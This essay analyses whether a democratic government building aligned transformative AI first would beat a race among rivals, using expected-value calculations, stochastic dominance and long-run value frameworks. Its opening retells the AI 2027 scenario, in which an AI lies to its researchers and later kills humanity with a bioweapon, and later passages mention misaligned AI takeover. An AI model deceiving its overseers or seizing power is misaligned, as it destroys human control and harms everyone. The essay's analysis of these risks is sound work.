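# Would it be better for a democratic government to build aligned transformative AI first than for rivals to race for it?

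## The question and where it came from

Many strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the claim that the future will go better if a democratic government is the first to build transformative AI that obeys it than if rival states and companies race to build it. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A race here means competition in which each developer gives up caution for speed because it fears that a rival will finish first.

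*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, illustrates both sides. OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads American AI research, discovers that its AI has been lying to its researchers. China is only a few months behind. In one ending, the US government merges the country's leading AI projects, outside researchers join, and the enlarged project switches to AI systems whose reasoning people can read. It then builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. In the other ending, OpenBrain continues at full speed. The US government, impressed by test results and worried about China, deploys the AI throughout the military and among policymakers. But the AI has its own goals, and once there are enough robots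 to keep industry running, it releases a bioweapon that kills everyone.

These are stories, with endings chosen to be very different. The United States is ahead of China in both, so being first does not alone explain why one ends well and the other badly. In the good ending, the committee in charge includes unelected executives, and things turn out well because its members happen to want good things.

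### Basic concepts

People who use the term "transformative AI" mean the comparison with the industrial revolution literally. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that most readers took the definition too lightly, because people who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. (Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is now called Coefficient Giving.) He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Other writers discuss superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and much of their reasoning applies here too.

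AI could cause such a large change by speeding up research. Holden Karnofsky, who according to Coefficient Giving co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years before he left in 2024, describes the mechanism in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. For most of economic history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. AI that can do research would restore the loop, because extra resources would fund more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

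An AI is *aligned*, as the word is used here, if it does what its developers intend, whether or not their intentions are good. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would count as aligned. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build aligned AI would, by default, control how that AI behaves and how the project's later systems behave. Someone in the project has to decide which written principles the AI will follow, and the obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say where those principles are unclear or need changing.

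A *lead* is the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival. In most industries, a lead of a few months is worth some market share, but in transformative AI it could be worth far more. Karnofsky thinks AI could produce hundreds of years of scientific progress in a few months. If so, a developer with a lead of a few months would have technology effectively hundreds of years ahead of everyone else's. He compares this imbalance to the period when a few smallish European states took over much of the world.

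At the extreme, the leader would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the EA Forum's reference page of that name defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The page points readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what others have, so a weapon that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

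Tom Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, asked whether a country could come to dominate others through economic growth alone, without military force. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. If growth keeps accelerating, a country that starts earlier pulls further and further ahead. Suppose an economy's first doubling takes twelve months, the next six and the next three, and a second country follows the same path a year later. When the second country starts, the leader is twice its size. Six months later the leader is almost three times its size, and three months after that almost five times. Davidson concludes that the leader in AI could eventually produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to. He leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

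The last concept is *lock-in*, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically permanent. Past regimes have not been permanent, partly because they needed people to serve them. Anthropic (2026) notes in *2028* that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove this dependence. Karnofsky considers societies of "digital people", computer simulations of particular persons. Such people would not have to age or die, and whoever ran the computers could program the society to reset to an earlier state whenever, for example, a different party came to power. He finds this disturbing but adds that the same stability could protect human rights permanently.

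Together, these ideas explain why the first developer might shape the very long run. AI would speed up technology, turning a short lead into a large advantage that the leader could then make permanent. Any of these steps could fail. Rivals may catch up or steal the AI, or the leader may decline to dominate anyone. The company Anthropic strongly wants democracies to lead, but it says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It expects a continuing contest instead, in which case coming first would still matter but would be less decisive.

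### Caution and competition

In his blog post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky (2021) set out the disagreement behind the claim. He describes two frames for thinking about the arrival of transformative AI: "caution", which is about how people build it, and "competition", which is about who does.

From the first point of view, the danger is haste. Karnofsky ranks four kinds of transition from worst to best. The worst is misaligned AI, where systems with their own objectives push humanity aside. Next is what he calls adversarial technological maturity, where people control the AI, but countries or coalitions race to outgrow one another or go to war because so much is at stake in so short a time. One result could be a single person controlling a large part of the galaxy. The third, which is better, is for countries to negotiate in advance over who may do what.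 The best is enough coordination to delay every irreversible step while people work out together what they want from the future. He grants that adversarial maturity could be worse than misaligned AI if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. But if the ranking is broadly right, it is a reason to build trust between the major powers and to discourage governments and investors from putting large sums into AI.

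The competition frame starts from the fact that somebody will make the decisions. If one country develops the AI first, its government may decide how to regulate an explosion of new technologies. It then matters a great deal whether that government is authoritarian, whether it understands the risks, and whether it would use the technology to entrench one group. This is a reason for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, and for speeding up companies whose leaders seem wise. But Karnofsky admits that there is no government he feels great about trusting not to entrench one group.

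Karnofsky expected the competition frame to get too much weight, because people find it easier to get excited about good guys beating bad guys than about avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone, and they are too sure who the good guys are. Helping a favoured country or company go faster is also lucrative and exciting, unlike slowing down. These are reasons to be suspicious of why people hold a view, but the view may still be correct. Karnofsky seems to accept this, since he puts serious weight on both frames and says he remains quite uncertain which is more helpful.

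Much of the disagreement comes down to how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, who wins hardly matters, because a hurried winner will not control what it has built. If it is easy, the main remaining question is who directs the AI. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents thought there was less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the goodness of the future, others put it above 95%, and the rest gave answers everywhere in between. The survey is at least five years old, and an informal poll is weak evidence of the true probability, but it does show that specialists at the time were far from agreeing on the question that most affects the choice between the frames.

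People can also combine the frames. Someone who mainly wants caution might favor haste now, so that one country gets far enough ahead to slow down later and work on safety. The claim that a democratic government should come first is then partly a claim about safety.

### What is coming first worth?

Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, turned the disagreement into questions that researchers could try to answer. He asked how to value possible long-run outcomes relative to each other, from near-utopia to a world run by misaligned AI. He also asked how much better some medium-run outcomes are than others, such as country A developing transformative AI first rather than country B, company A rather than company B, or the technology arriving five years sooner or later. As an alternative to either country coming first, he listed a gradual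 and consistently multipolar process, in which several powers hold advanced AI and none dominates.

The second question depends on the first. Whether it is good for country A to come first depends on how that changes the chances of various long-run outcomes and how good those outcomes are, so nobody needs to value it for its own sake. To judge this, we would need to know, among other things, how competent each government is at understanding and reducing catastrophic risks, and whether it would leave room for long reflection if it became dominant. We would also need to know how likely each country is to come first if nothing changes, and how much policies such as immigration rules, subsidies for chip factories and export controls would shift those odds. The prospects for enforceable agreements matter too, as does whether an alignment method discovered in one country would be applied in another.

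Karnofsky also identified a trade-off in nearly every option. Most steps that make transformative AI more likely to end up in "the right hands" also risk speeding up its development and intensifying a race, which leaves less time for alignment. Appeals for caution, on the other hand, may slow down the developers one would want to win, because the more responsible developers are probably the ones who respond. Either effect may be small, and some work, such as technical research on alignment, largely avoids the trade-off. Judging any other measure requires knowing how it affects everyone's speed of development, as well as whether it helps the preferred country.

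Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, led an attempt to put all of this into one rough spreadsheet, which the organisation called an integrated model. It contained the default odds that each country would have a decisive lead in AI, estimates of how various interventions would change those odds, and the odds of different outcomes if a particular country had the lead. The team then tried many combinations of assumptions to see which conclusions held in all of them and which assumptions affected the results most.

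Karnofsky found the model hard to follow and probably brittle, since small choices about how to set it up might change the answer a lot. He thought people would be right to mock the model if Open Philanthropy relied on it in that form for high-stakes decisions. Such a model would be brittle because a typical intervention slightly raises both the chance that the preferred country leads and the chance of a disaster on the way. Whether the intervention does good on balance depends on the difference between these two small effects, which nobody has measured. Karnofsky's description reports no results, so the model is mainly useful for showing what an answer would require.

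### Two different claims

Discussions of this subject often conflate two claims that need separate support. The conditional claim is that if a democratic government built aligned AI first, that would be better than a race. The policy claim is that trying to bring this about is better than not trying.

Somebody can accept the conditional claim and reject the policy claim, just as a patient can prefer recovery to illness and still refuse an operation that usually fails. The conditional claim assumes that the government has succeeded, whereas the policy claim is about whether to make an attempt that may go wrong. A government that sets out to be first may lose, win with an AI that it cannot control, or win after it has stopped being democratic in any useful sense. Its effort may also frighten rivals into hurrying and so cause the race it was meant to prevent.

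Most public arguments on this question are for particular policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and so has a commercial interest in the matter, argued in May 2026 that tighter export controls on chips, together with action against Chinese firms that copy American models, could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its alternative scenario for 2028, China is nearly level with the United States. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to keep America ahead. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026) reports Clayton saying, "The risk of not being first is high," and adding that being first would make it easier to address the risks.

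Neither of these proposes a government-led project, which here means a project, owned or directed by a government, to build transformative AI. The lead Anthropic describes belongs to companies based in democracies. The Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task Force* (2026) describes a task force that coordinates federal efforts and consults AI companies, among others. A country can be ahead in AI while its elected government has little say over what the leading AI does, so an argument that American companies should stay ahead is at most part of an argument that a democratic government should hold the technology.

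The question also leaves out other options. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote the two endings of *AI 2027*, have since recommended one in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Karnofsky guessed in 2022 that one could productively spend billions of dollars on making a particular country's success more likely, but he first wanted the bet to look good on the best reasoning available, with every strong counterargument examined.

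## The comparison as a calculation, and why "better than extinction" does not settle it

The conditional claim compares a known outcome, in which a democratic government has already built AI that obeys it, with a race between several developers that nobody knows the end of. Everyone might die, or humanity might survive into one of many futures, some of them possibly very good. Anyone considering spending billions of dollars to bring about the democratic outcome needs a way to weigh it against all the ways the race could end.

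Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) scores long-run futures by how much difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Extinction therefore scores 0. The best feasible future, defined as one so good that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better, scores 1. A future that scores 0.1 could be far nicer than the present and still be only a tenth as valuable as the best feasible one.

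The comparison then needs three quantities:

- *d*, the value of the democratic outcome
- *p*, the chance that the race ends in extinction
- *s*, the average value of the race if humanity survives it

The race's *expected value* is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Extinction adds nothing to this average, so the race is worth (1 − *p*)*s*. The conditional claim holds when

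*d* > (1 − *p*)*s*

An AI takeover that leaves some people alive does not fit neatly into either *p* or *s*. Forethought treats any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive, so a takeover that leaves almost nothing of value can be counted in *p*. A takeover that leaves something worthwhile would need its own term, equal to its probability times its value.

All the numbers that follow are illustrations, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

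### Beating extinction and beating the race

The weakest assumption about good futures is that they are better than extinction, which on this scale means *d* is above 0. That doesn't determine how *d* compares with *s*. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.1, so the race has an expected value of 0.07. A democratic outcome worth 0.01 is better than extinction but much worse than the race, even though the race has a 30% chance of killing everyone.

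Some people who study the long-run future assign similarly low values. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% and thinks that a surviving future would probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. When quality is this low, a small difference in it can outweigh a large difference in the chance of survival. Taking 80% and 10% as round numbers, MacAskill calculates that improving surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the whole 20% risk of not surviving.

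Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates two ways of improving the long-run future: making a catastrophe less likely, and improving what happens if there is no catastrophe. The same split works here. The advantage of the democratic outcome over the race is

*d* − (1 − *p*)*s* = *ps* + (*d* − *s*)

Here *ps* is the gain from removing the extinction risk, and *d* − *s* is the gain or loss in quality. In the example above, the gain from removing the risk is 0.03 and the loss in quality is 0.09.

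Forethought's article contains a case with the same structure. Small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government. But this government would be more authoritarian and allow less diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If surviving without the world government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, forming it is worth 0.95 and not forming it is worth 0.99 on average.

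The condition also implies that the democratic outcome is better than the race when *p*, the race's chance of ending in extinction, exceeds 1 − *d*/*s*. If *s* is 0.1, democratic outcomes worth 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01 are all better than extinction, but they are better than the race only if *p* exceeds 10%, 50% and 90% respectively.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a threshold of the same form. In its model, two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. The side that finishes first wins if its AI is aligned, and otherwise everyone is doomed. Each side prefers winning to a joint pause, and a joint pause to doom. If doom is as bad as winning is good, each side gains by breaking an agreement to pause unless the chance of doom is at least 50%. If doom is 9 times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. All three cases rank the outcomes the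 same way and differ only in the size of the gaps between outcomes.

The average *s* also includes races that the democratic government wins anyway, which makes it harder for the race to come out ahead. Suppose *p* is 0.3, and the government wins in half of the surviving futures and does as well as it would have without a race. The other half would then have to be about 1.86 times as good as the democratic outcome for the race to be better overall. If the government never won, the surviving futures would have to be only about 1.43 times as good.

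Being better than extinction is enough in one case, when surviving race futures have an average value *s* below zero. If extinction is the only other way the race can end, the race's expected value is (1 − *p*)*s*, which is also below zero, so any positive *d* is better. Whether surviving futures can be worse than extinction is a separate question.

### Reasoning from a ranking alone

Many people are more confident about how to rank outcomes than about what numbers to assign them. Someone might be sure that a democratic future is better than a dictatorship, and that both are better than extinction, but have no idea by how much. A ranking alone can sometimes settle the comparison, but only under a strict condition.

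Suppose we know only how the possible outcomes rank. Then the democratic outcome is certain to be at least as good in expectation as the race if and only if no possible race outcome ranks above it.

One half of the proof is that if no race outcome ranks above the democratic outcome, each race outcome is worth at most *d*, so their average is also at most *d*.

For the other half, suppose that some race outcome ranks above the democratic one and has a probability *c*, which may be small. Any values that respect the ranking are allowed, so we can set the value of this outcome at 0.9 and keep the values of the democratic outcome, *d*, and everything below it as close to zero as we like. The race is then worth roughly 0.9*c* or more. If *c* is 1%, for example, the race is worth about 0.009, and *d* could be 0.001. These values fit the ranking and make the race better, so the ranking cannot guarantee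 that the democratic outcome is at least as good.

The democratic outcome must therefore be at least as good as every possible result of a race, not just the most likely one or nearly all of them. For example, the guarantee would fail if a race could end with winners who share power, turn out to be unusually wise, and do better than the democratic government would. The assumption that good futures are better than extinction falls far short of this condition, because it does not rank good futures against one another.

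None of this favours the race. The race might end in extinction, which ranks below the democratic outcome, so a ranking alone doesn't guarantee that the race is better either. Someone who knows only how the outcomes rank, and not how much better or worse each one is, usually can't tell which option is better.

### When the democratic outcome is uncertain too

A government with aligned AI could use it well or badly, so having a democratic government build it first is also a gamble. A ranking of outcomes is sometimes enough to show which of two gambles is better, when one has what decision theorists call *first-order stochastic dominance* over the other. One gamble dominates another if, for every outcome, it has at least as high a chance of producing that outcome or a better one, and for at least one outcome the chance is higher.

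Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) illustrates this with two tickets for a coin toss. One pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails. The other pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. The tails ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but it still dominates, because both tickets have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the tails ticket can pay $2. It would also dominate if the larger prize were $1.01 or $1 million, because only the order of the prizes matters.

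The table below applies the idea to a race and two imaginary democratic governments. The four outcomes, from worst to best, are extinction, a bad future in which humanity survives, a middling one and an excellent one.

| Chance of an outcome at least this good | Race | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad surviving future | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Middling future | 40% | 65% | 75% |
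| Excellent future | 10% | 15% | 5% |

Government A dominates the race, so anyone who accepts the ranking should prefer it. Government B does not dominate the race because, although it removes the risk of extinction and is much more likely to lead to at least a middling future, it is only half as likely to lead to an excellent one.

Whether B is better than the race depends on how much middling and bad futures are worth relative to an excellent one. If an excellent future is worth 1, a middling one 0.5 and a bad one 0.1, B is worth about 0.43 and the race 0.28. If a middling future is worth only 0.02 and a bad one 0.01, B is worth about 0.07 and the race 0.11. Someone who thinks excellent futures are vastly better than middling ones could therefore prefer the race, despite its 30% chance of extinction.

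Princeton's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), a set of lecture notes on the economics of uncertainty, proves the general result. Let *F*₁(*x*) be the chance that gamble 1 yields *x* or less, let *F*₂(*x*) be the same for gamble 2, and let *u* be any function that assigns higher values to better outcomes. Integration by parts shows that gamble 1's expected value exceeds gamble 2's by

∫ *u*′(*x*) [*F*₂(*x*) − *F*₁(*x*)] d*x*

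The slope *u*′ is always positive. If gamble 1 dominates, the bracket is never negative, so gamble 1 is better for every such *u*. If the bracket is negative over some range, one can choose a *u* that is steep in that range and almost flat everywhere else, which makes gamble 2 better. This is the squeezing argument applied to a curve instead of a list. In the special case where the democratic outcome is certain, it has no chance of exceeding *d*, so it can dominate only if the race has no chance of exceeding *d* either.

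Dominance could arise fairly naturally. Suppose the democratic government would produce excellent, middling and bad futures in the same proportions as a race that humanity survives, but with no risk of extinction. Its gamble would dominate the race as long as every future in which humanity survives was better than extinction. If some were worse, its gamble would not dominate, because removing the risk of extinction would make those futures more likely too.

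Tarsney notes that almost nobody who studies rational choice objects to rejecting dominated options. Where neither option dominates, the standard axioms of decision theory allow either preference, because they do not specify how averse to risk a person should be about things like lives saved. The condition *d* > (1 − *p*)*s* assumes risk neutrality. A cautious person might instead value a future by the square root of its score, so that each further gain counts for less. With *p* at 0.3 and every surviving race future worth 0.1, this person would accept a democratic outcome worth more than 0.049, while a risk-neutral person would require more than 0.07. But the cautious person would still prefer the race to a democratic outcome worth 0.01.

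Tarsney mainly argues that people have less freedom in how they treat risk than this suggests. If someone is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of their choice, the option with the higher expected value can become dominant. It is unclear how far this applies here, because the uncertainty would have to be large compared with the value of humanity's whole future.

### Premises that would rescue the claim

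Someone who starts from the assumption that good futures beat extinction can reach the conditional claim by adding any one of these premises:

- Democratic futures are on average at least as good as surviving race futures, which are themselves better than extinction on average, and the race carries some risk of extinction.
- Surviving race futures are on average no better than extinction.
- Surviving race futures are better than the democratic outcome by no more than some factor, and the extinction risk is high enough to make up for it. If they are at most twice as good, any risk above 50% is enough.
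- Almost all surviving futures, including the democratic one, are about equally good, and the race's extinction risk is larger than the small differences between them.

Most supporters of the claim probably assume that democratic futures are at least as good as race futures in which humanity survives. That premise may well be true, but the badness of extinction is no evidence for it, because the premise only compares futures without extinction. Supporting it requires an argument about what governments and other winners would do with the technology.

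The idea that surviving futures are about equally good has a longer history. Nick Bostrom suggested that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. A strict version of this idea, which Forethought's 2026 article calls *Dichotomy*, holds that futures cluster around a value near zero and a high value, with little in between, and that nothing people do can produce a future outside the clusters. If this were true and the democratic outcome belonged to the high cluster, the comparison would depend only on the risk of ending up in the low one. For example, with *d* at 0.90, *s* at 0.95 and *p* at 0.3, the race is worth about 0.67, so the democratic outcome is much better.

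Forethought considers several reasons for believing Dichotomy. One is that any civilisation that gets a few basic things right might keep improving until it is close to ideal. Forethought doubts this, partly because an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Another is that value may have a fairly low ceiling, so that many pleasant futures come close to the maximum. This fits common sense, since hardly anyone would swap a guaranteed world of a hundred billion free and happy people for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Still, Forethought does not think that a ceiling on value strongly supports Dichotomy.

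Its more general objection is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If one group uses its half well and another wastes the rest, the result lies between the clusters. Forethought also argues that Dichotomy fails under uncertainty about morality and the facts. This seems right for this comparison. Someone who thinks a future is equally likely to be worth 0.02 or 0.9 has to plan as if it were worth 0.46, whichever figure is correct.

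Even if Dichotomy is true, the weak assumption is not enough, because a future worth 0.001 is better than extinction but still in the low cluster. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about Forethought's argument, replied that most lasting lock-ins would leave the world less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. This may be a sensible use of the term, but relabelling bad race outcomes as catastrophes raises both *p* and *s*, and changes the race's total value only by removing whatever small value those outcomes had. The label would also apply to a mediocre future locked in by a democratic government.

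### The value of trying

The policy claim needs two more quantities, because an attempt to reach the democratic outcome can fail. Let *q* be the chance that it succeeds, and *f* the average value of the future if it fails. Trying is then worth *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If the alternative is a race, and *d* is above *f*, trying pays when

*q* > (value of race − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose again that the race is worth 0.07. A failed attempt might make rivals hurry, raising the risk of extinction from 30% to 50% while leaving surviving futures as good as before, so *f* would be 0.05. If the democratic outcome is worth 0.15, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 20%. If the democratic outcome is worth 0.08, the chance must be above about 67%. The conditional claim is true in both cases, since 0.08 is more than 0.07, but a government with a 50% chance of success should try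 only in the first case.

The required chance of success also depends on how much harm failure does:

| Value of failure (*f*) | Democratic outcome worth 0.08 | Worth 0.15 | Worth 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 50% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.03 | 80% | 33% | 9% |
| 0 | 88% | 47% | 14% |

A very good democratic outcome can justify an attempt that will probably fail. If the outcome would be only slightly better than the race, success has to be likely unless a failed attempt would be barely worse. If a failed attempt would be no worse than the race, any chance of success justifies trying. If both the democratic outcome and a failed attempt would be worse than the race, trying is a mistake however likely it is to succeed.

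The answer is also very sensitive to small errors when *d* is close to the value of the race. With *d* at 0.08 and *f* at 0.05, raising the value of the race from 0.06 to 0.08 raises the required chance of success from 33% to 100%. With *d* at 0.15, the same change raises it only from 10% to 30%. Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet had many more inputs than this, so Karnofsky's worry that it was brittle is easy to understand.

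How a government tries to build first will also change several quantities at once. Suppose the democratic outcome is worth 0.15. A crash programme might have a 40% chance of success but frighten rivals so much that failure is worth only 0.02. A quieter effort might have a 25% chance of success, with failure worth 0.06. The crash programme is then worth 0.072 and the quieter effort about 0.083, so the quieter effort is better despite its lower chance of success.

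### The word "aligned"

The conditional claim compares *aligned* AI built by a democratic government with a race between rivals. Assuming alignment removes the risk of misaligned AI, which may be the greatest danger on the democratic side, but leaves that risk in the race. Part of the democratic outcome's apparent advantage therefore comes from this assumption rather than from democracy.

The economist Harold Demsetz, in a 1969 essay discussed in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), criticised much writing on economic policy for comparing an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one. He called this the "nirvana" approach and contrasted it with comparing real institutions with each other. Comparing a race that might go wrong with a government project that has already gone right is an example of the nirvana approach.

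One remedy is to stop assuming that either side's AI will be aligned. The government-led project would then have its own risk of causing extinction, and *d* would be the value of the future if it did not. If the race is worth 0.07 and *d* is 0.08, a 12.5% risk of extinction from the government-led project would cancel its advantage. If *d* is 0.15, the project would still be better than the race at any risk up to 53%.

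Another remedy is to assume aligned AI on both sides. If misalignment is the only way the race could cause extinction, the race is now worth the full 0.1. A democratic outcome worth 0.08 loses to it, and one worth 0.15 still wins. (If the race could also cause extinction through war, some of the risk would remain.)

A subtler problem is that a government's success in building aligned AI would be evidence about how hard alignment is. Forethought's 2025 paper gives an example of how much this kind of evidence can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and surviving futures worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and surviving futures worth 0.01. The expected value of a surviving future is initially 0.10. Learning that somebody has prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened raises the probability that the world is badly run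 from 50% to 95%, and lowers the expected value of a surviving future to 0.019.

Success at alignment could have a similar effect on *p*. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. A race has a 5% chance of ending in extinction if alignment is easy and 55% if it is hard, which averages to 30%. A government-led project succeeds 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard. If the project succeeds, there is about a 90% chance that alignment was easy, so a race would have had only about a 10% chance of ending in extinction. With *s* at 0.1, the race would have been worth about 0.09, so a democratic outcome worth 0.08 is no longer better than the race.

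A fair comparison would assume the same alignment difficulty and available techniques on both sides, and let each side's risk depend on its circumstances. The government's project might well be safer because it has time to be careful, but this needs evidence and can't be assumed by definition. The comparison should also average over the democratic governments that might win, including bad ones, just as *s* averages over the ways a race might end.

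People's willingness to race is weak evidence of a race's value. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In a large enough market, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. In RAND's model for comparing national strategies, each side weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks. This may help predict what governments will do, but their perceptions could be wrong.

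Judging the conditional claim requires estimates of *d* and *s* on the same scale, and estimates of the extinction risk from a race and from a government-led project facing the same alignment problem. Judging the policy claim also requires estimates of the chance that a particular attempt would succeed and of the value of the future if it failed, including the effects of anything the attempt had led rivals to do.

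## What makes a long-run future good

To compare a democratic government building aligned transformative AI first with rivals racing for it, we have to judge how good the long-run futures that might follow each would be. People can disagree about this even when they agree on all the facts about AI.

### The range of outcomes

In *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, an appendix to his 2022 list of research questions, Karnofsky describes the futures that could follow if transformative AI leads to lock-in. The world could become a utopia, about as good as possible and perhaps reached after a long period of reflection, or a dystopia, about as bad as possible. Misaligned AI might run the world, which he calls "paperclipping" after a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. A middling world could be very large but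 mediocre, for example under a world government whose leaders reflect little or don't much care about general flourishing. It could also be very good but small, if a misaligned AI left people a little utopia of their own, or it could stay multipolar.

A democratic government that builds aligned AI first avoids paperclipping, at least for now, but every other outcome on the list remains possible.

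Karnofsky complains that most people who think about how to value these outcomes are "all-in" on one ethical system, under which the odds of utopia (or of dystopia) are nearly all that matters. He says they treat anyone who disagrees as simply having different goals. He doubts that most people would endorse such a view on reflection, including those who insist they would. Even if they would, he thinks it is worth looking for "compromise valuations", a single way of valuing the outcomes, which people with different ethics could all gain by using.

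Suppose one donor cares only about the chance of utopia and another only about the chance of dystopia. The first funds work that raises the chance of utopia by 2 percentage points but also raises the chance of dystopia by 1. The second funds work that lowers the chance of dystopia by 2 points but also lowers the chance of utopia by 1. Together, they make utopia 1 point more likely and dystopia 1 point less likely. If each had instead funded work that raised the chance of utopia by 1.2 points and lowered the chance of dystopia by the same amount, utopia would have become 2.4 points more likely and dystopia 2.4 points less likely, which both donors would prefer.

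The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2022) soon tried to answer Karnofsky directly in *How should we value various possible long-run outcomes relative to each other*. The post scored a world that pursues many of the things people think are good at 8.3, and a world that pursues one thing close to the true value but not quite the same at 6.2. The median estimate of the future got 4.4. The blogger admits that the scores are intuitions, but there is an argument for their order. If happiness is what matters and an AI maximises the satisfaction of preferences instead, it may produce little happiness. Leaving out what matters could therefore be much worse than including some things that don't matter.

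### Survival times flourishing

The 2025 Forethought paper by MacAskill and Philip Trammell reduces the value of the future to two numbers. *Surviving*, or *S*, is the probability of getting through this century without locking in a nearly worthless future. *Flourishing*, or *F*, is the expected value of the future if we do. Since failing to survive counts as roughly zero,

expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

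This applies the earlier formula for the value of a race, (1 − *p*)*s*, to the future as a whole. It leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries because MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing we do now affects that chance. The assumption is convenient but doubtful here, since a world with one dominant power and a world with several might face quite different risks in those centuries.

With MacAskill's round numbers, 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing, the future is worth 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible future. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Leaving that risk alone and making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The gap depends on the starting estimates:

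| Chance of survival | Value given survival | Gain from ending the risk | Gain from full flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points |

Suppose that a government-led project would raise the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9, but that surviving futures would be worth 0.08 instead of 0.10, perhaps because the winner settles important questions too early. Expected value would fall from 0.080 to 0.072, even though the risk of catastrophe would halve. With a 0.9 chance of survival, the project would be an improvement only if surviving futures were worth more than about 0.089. A project that raised their value to 0.12 would be an improvement even if it cut the chance of survival to 0.7.

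### Why a pleasant future may miss most value

These results depend on *F* being low. Many people will find that hard to believe, because a rich, free and peaceful world sounds close to the best we could hope for. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call such a world "common-sense utopia". It has a hundred billion happy people at any time, who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

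Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this world could miss most of what was possible, and its inhabitants might never notice. If value adds up across lives, a civilisation that stays in one solar system may be billions of times less valuable than one that fills a galaxy. Its people might own digital minds that deserved to be free. Or they might give those minds the vote and soon lose control to them, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important. If only experience matters, lives full of friendship and achievement waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. But if knowledge and friendship matter too, a future of blissful machines has lost nearly everything of value. Many of these questions have no answer that is safe under every reasonable moral view.

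History gives this some support. Most people since the beginning of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and these wrongs were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. Today's farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery.

A single flaw could do this much damage if the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a toy model in which each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, but the average score is about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034.

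The low average depends largely on the assumption that the factors are independent. But a society that reasons well about animals will probably also reason well about digital minds. If all five factors were always equal, the average would be about 0.17, which is still low but more than five times as high as if they were independent. Whatever the factors have in common, such as a society's ability to notice its mistakes, would then be especially valuable.

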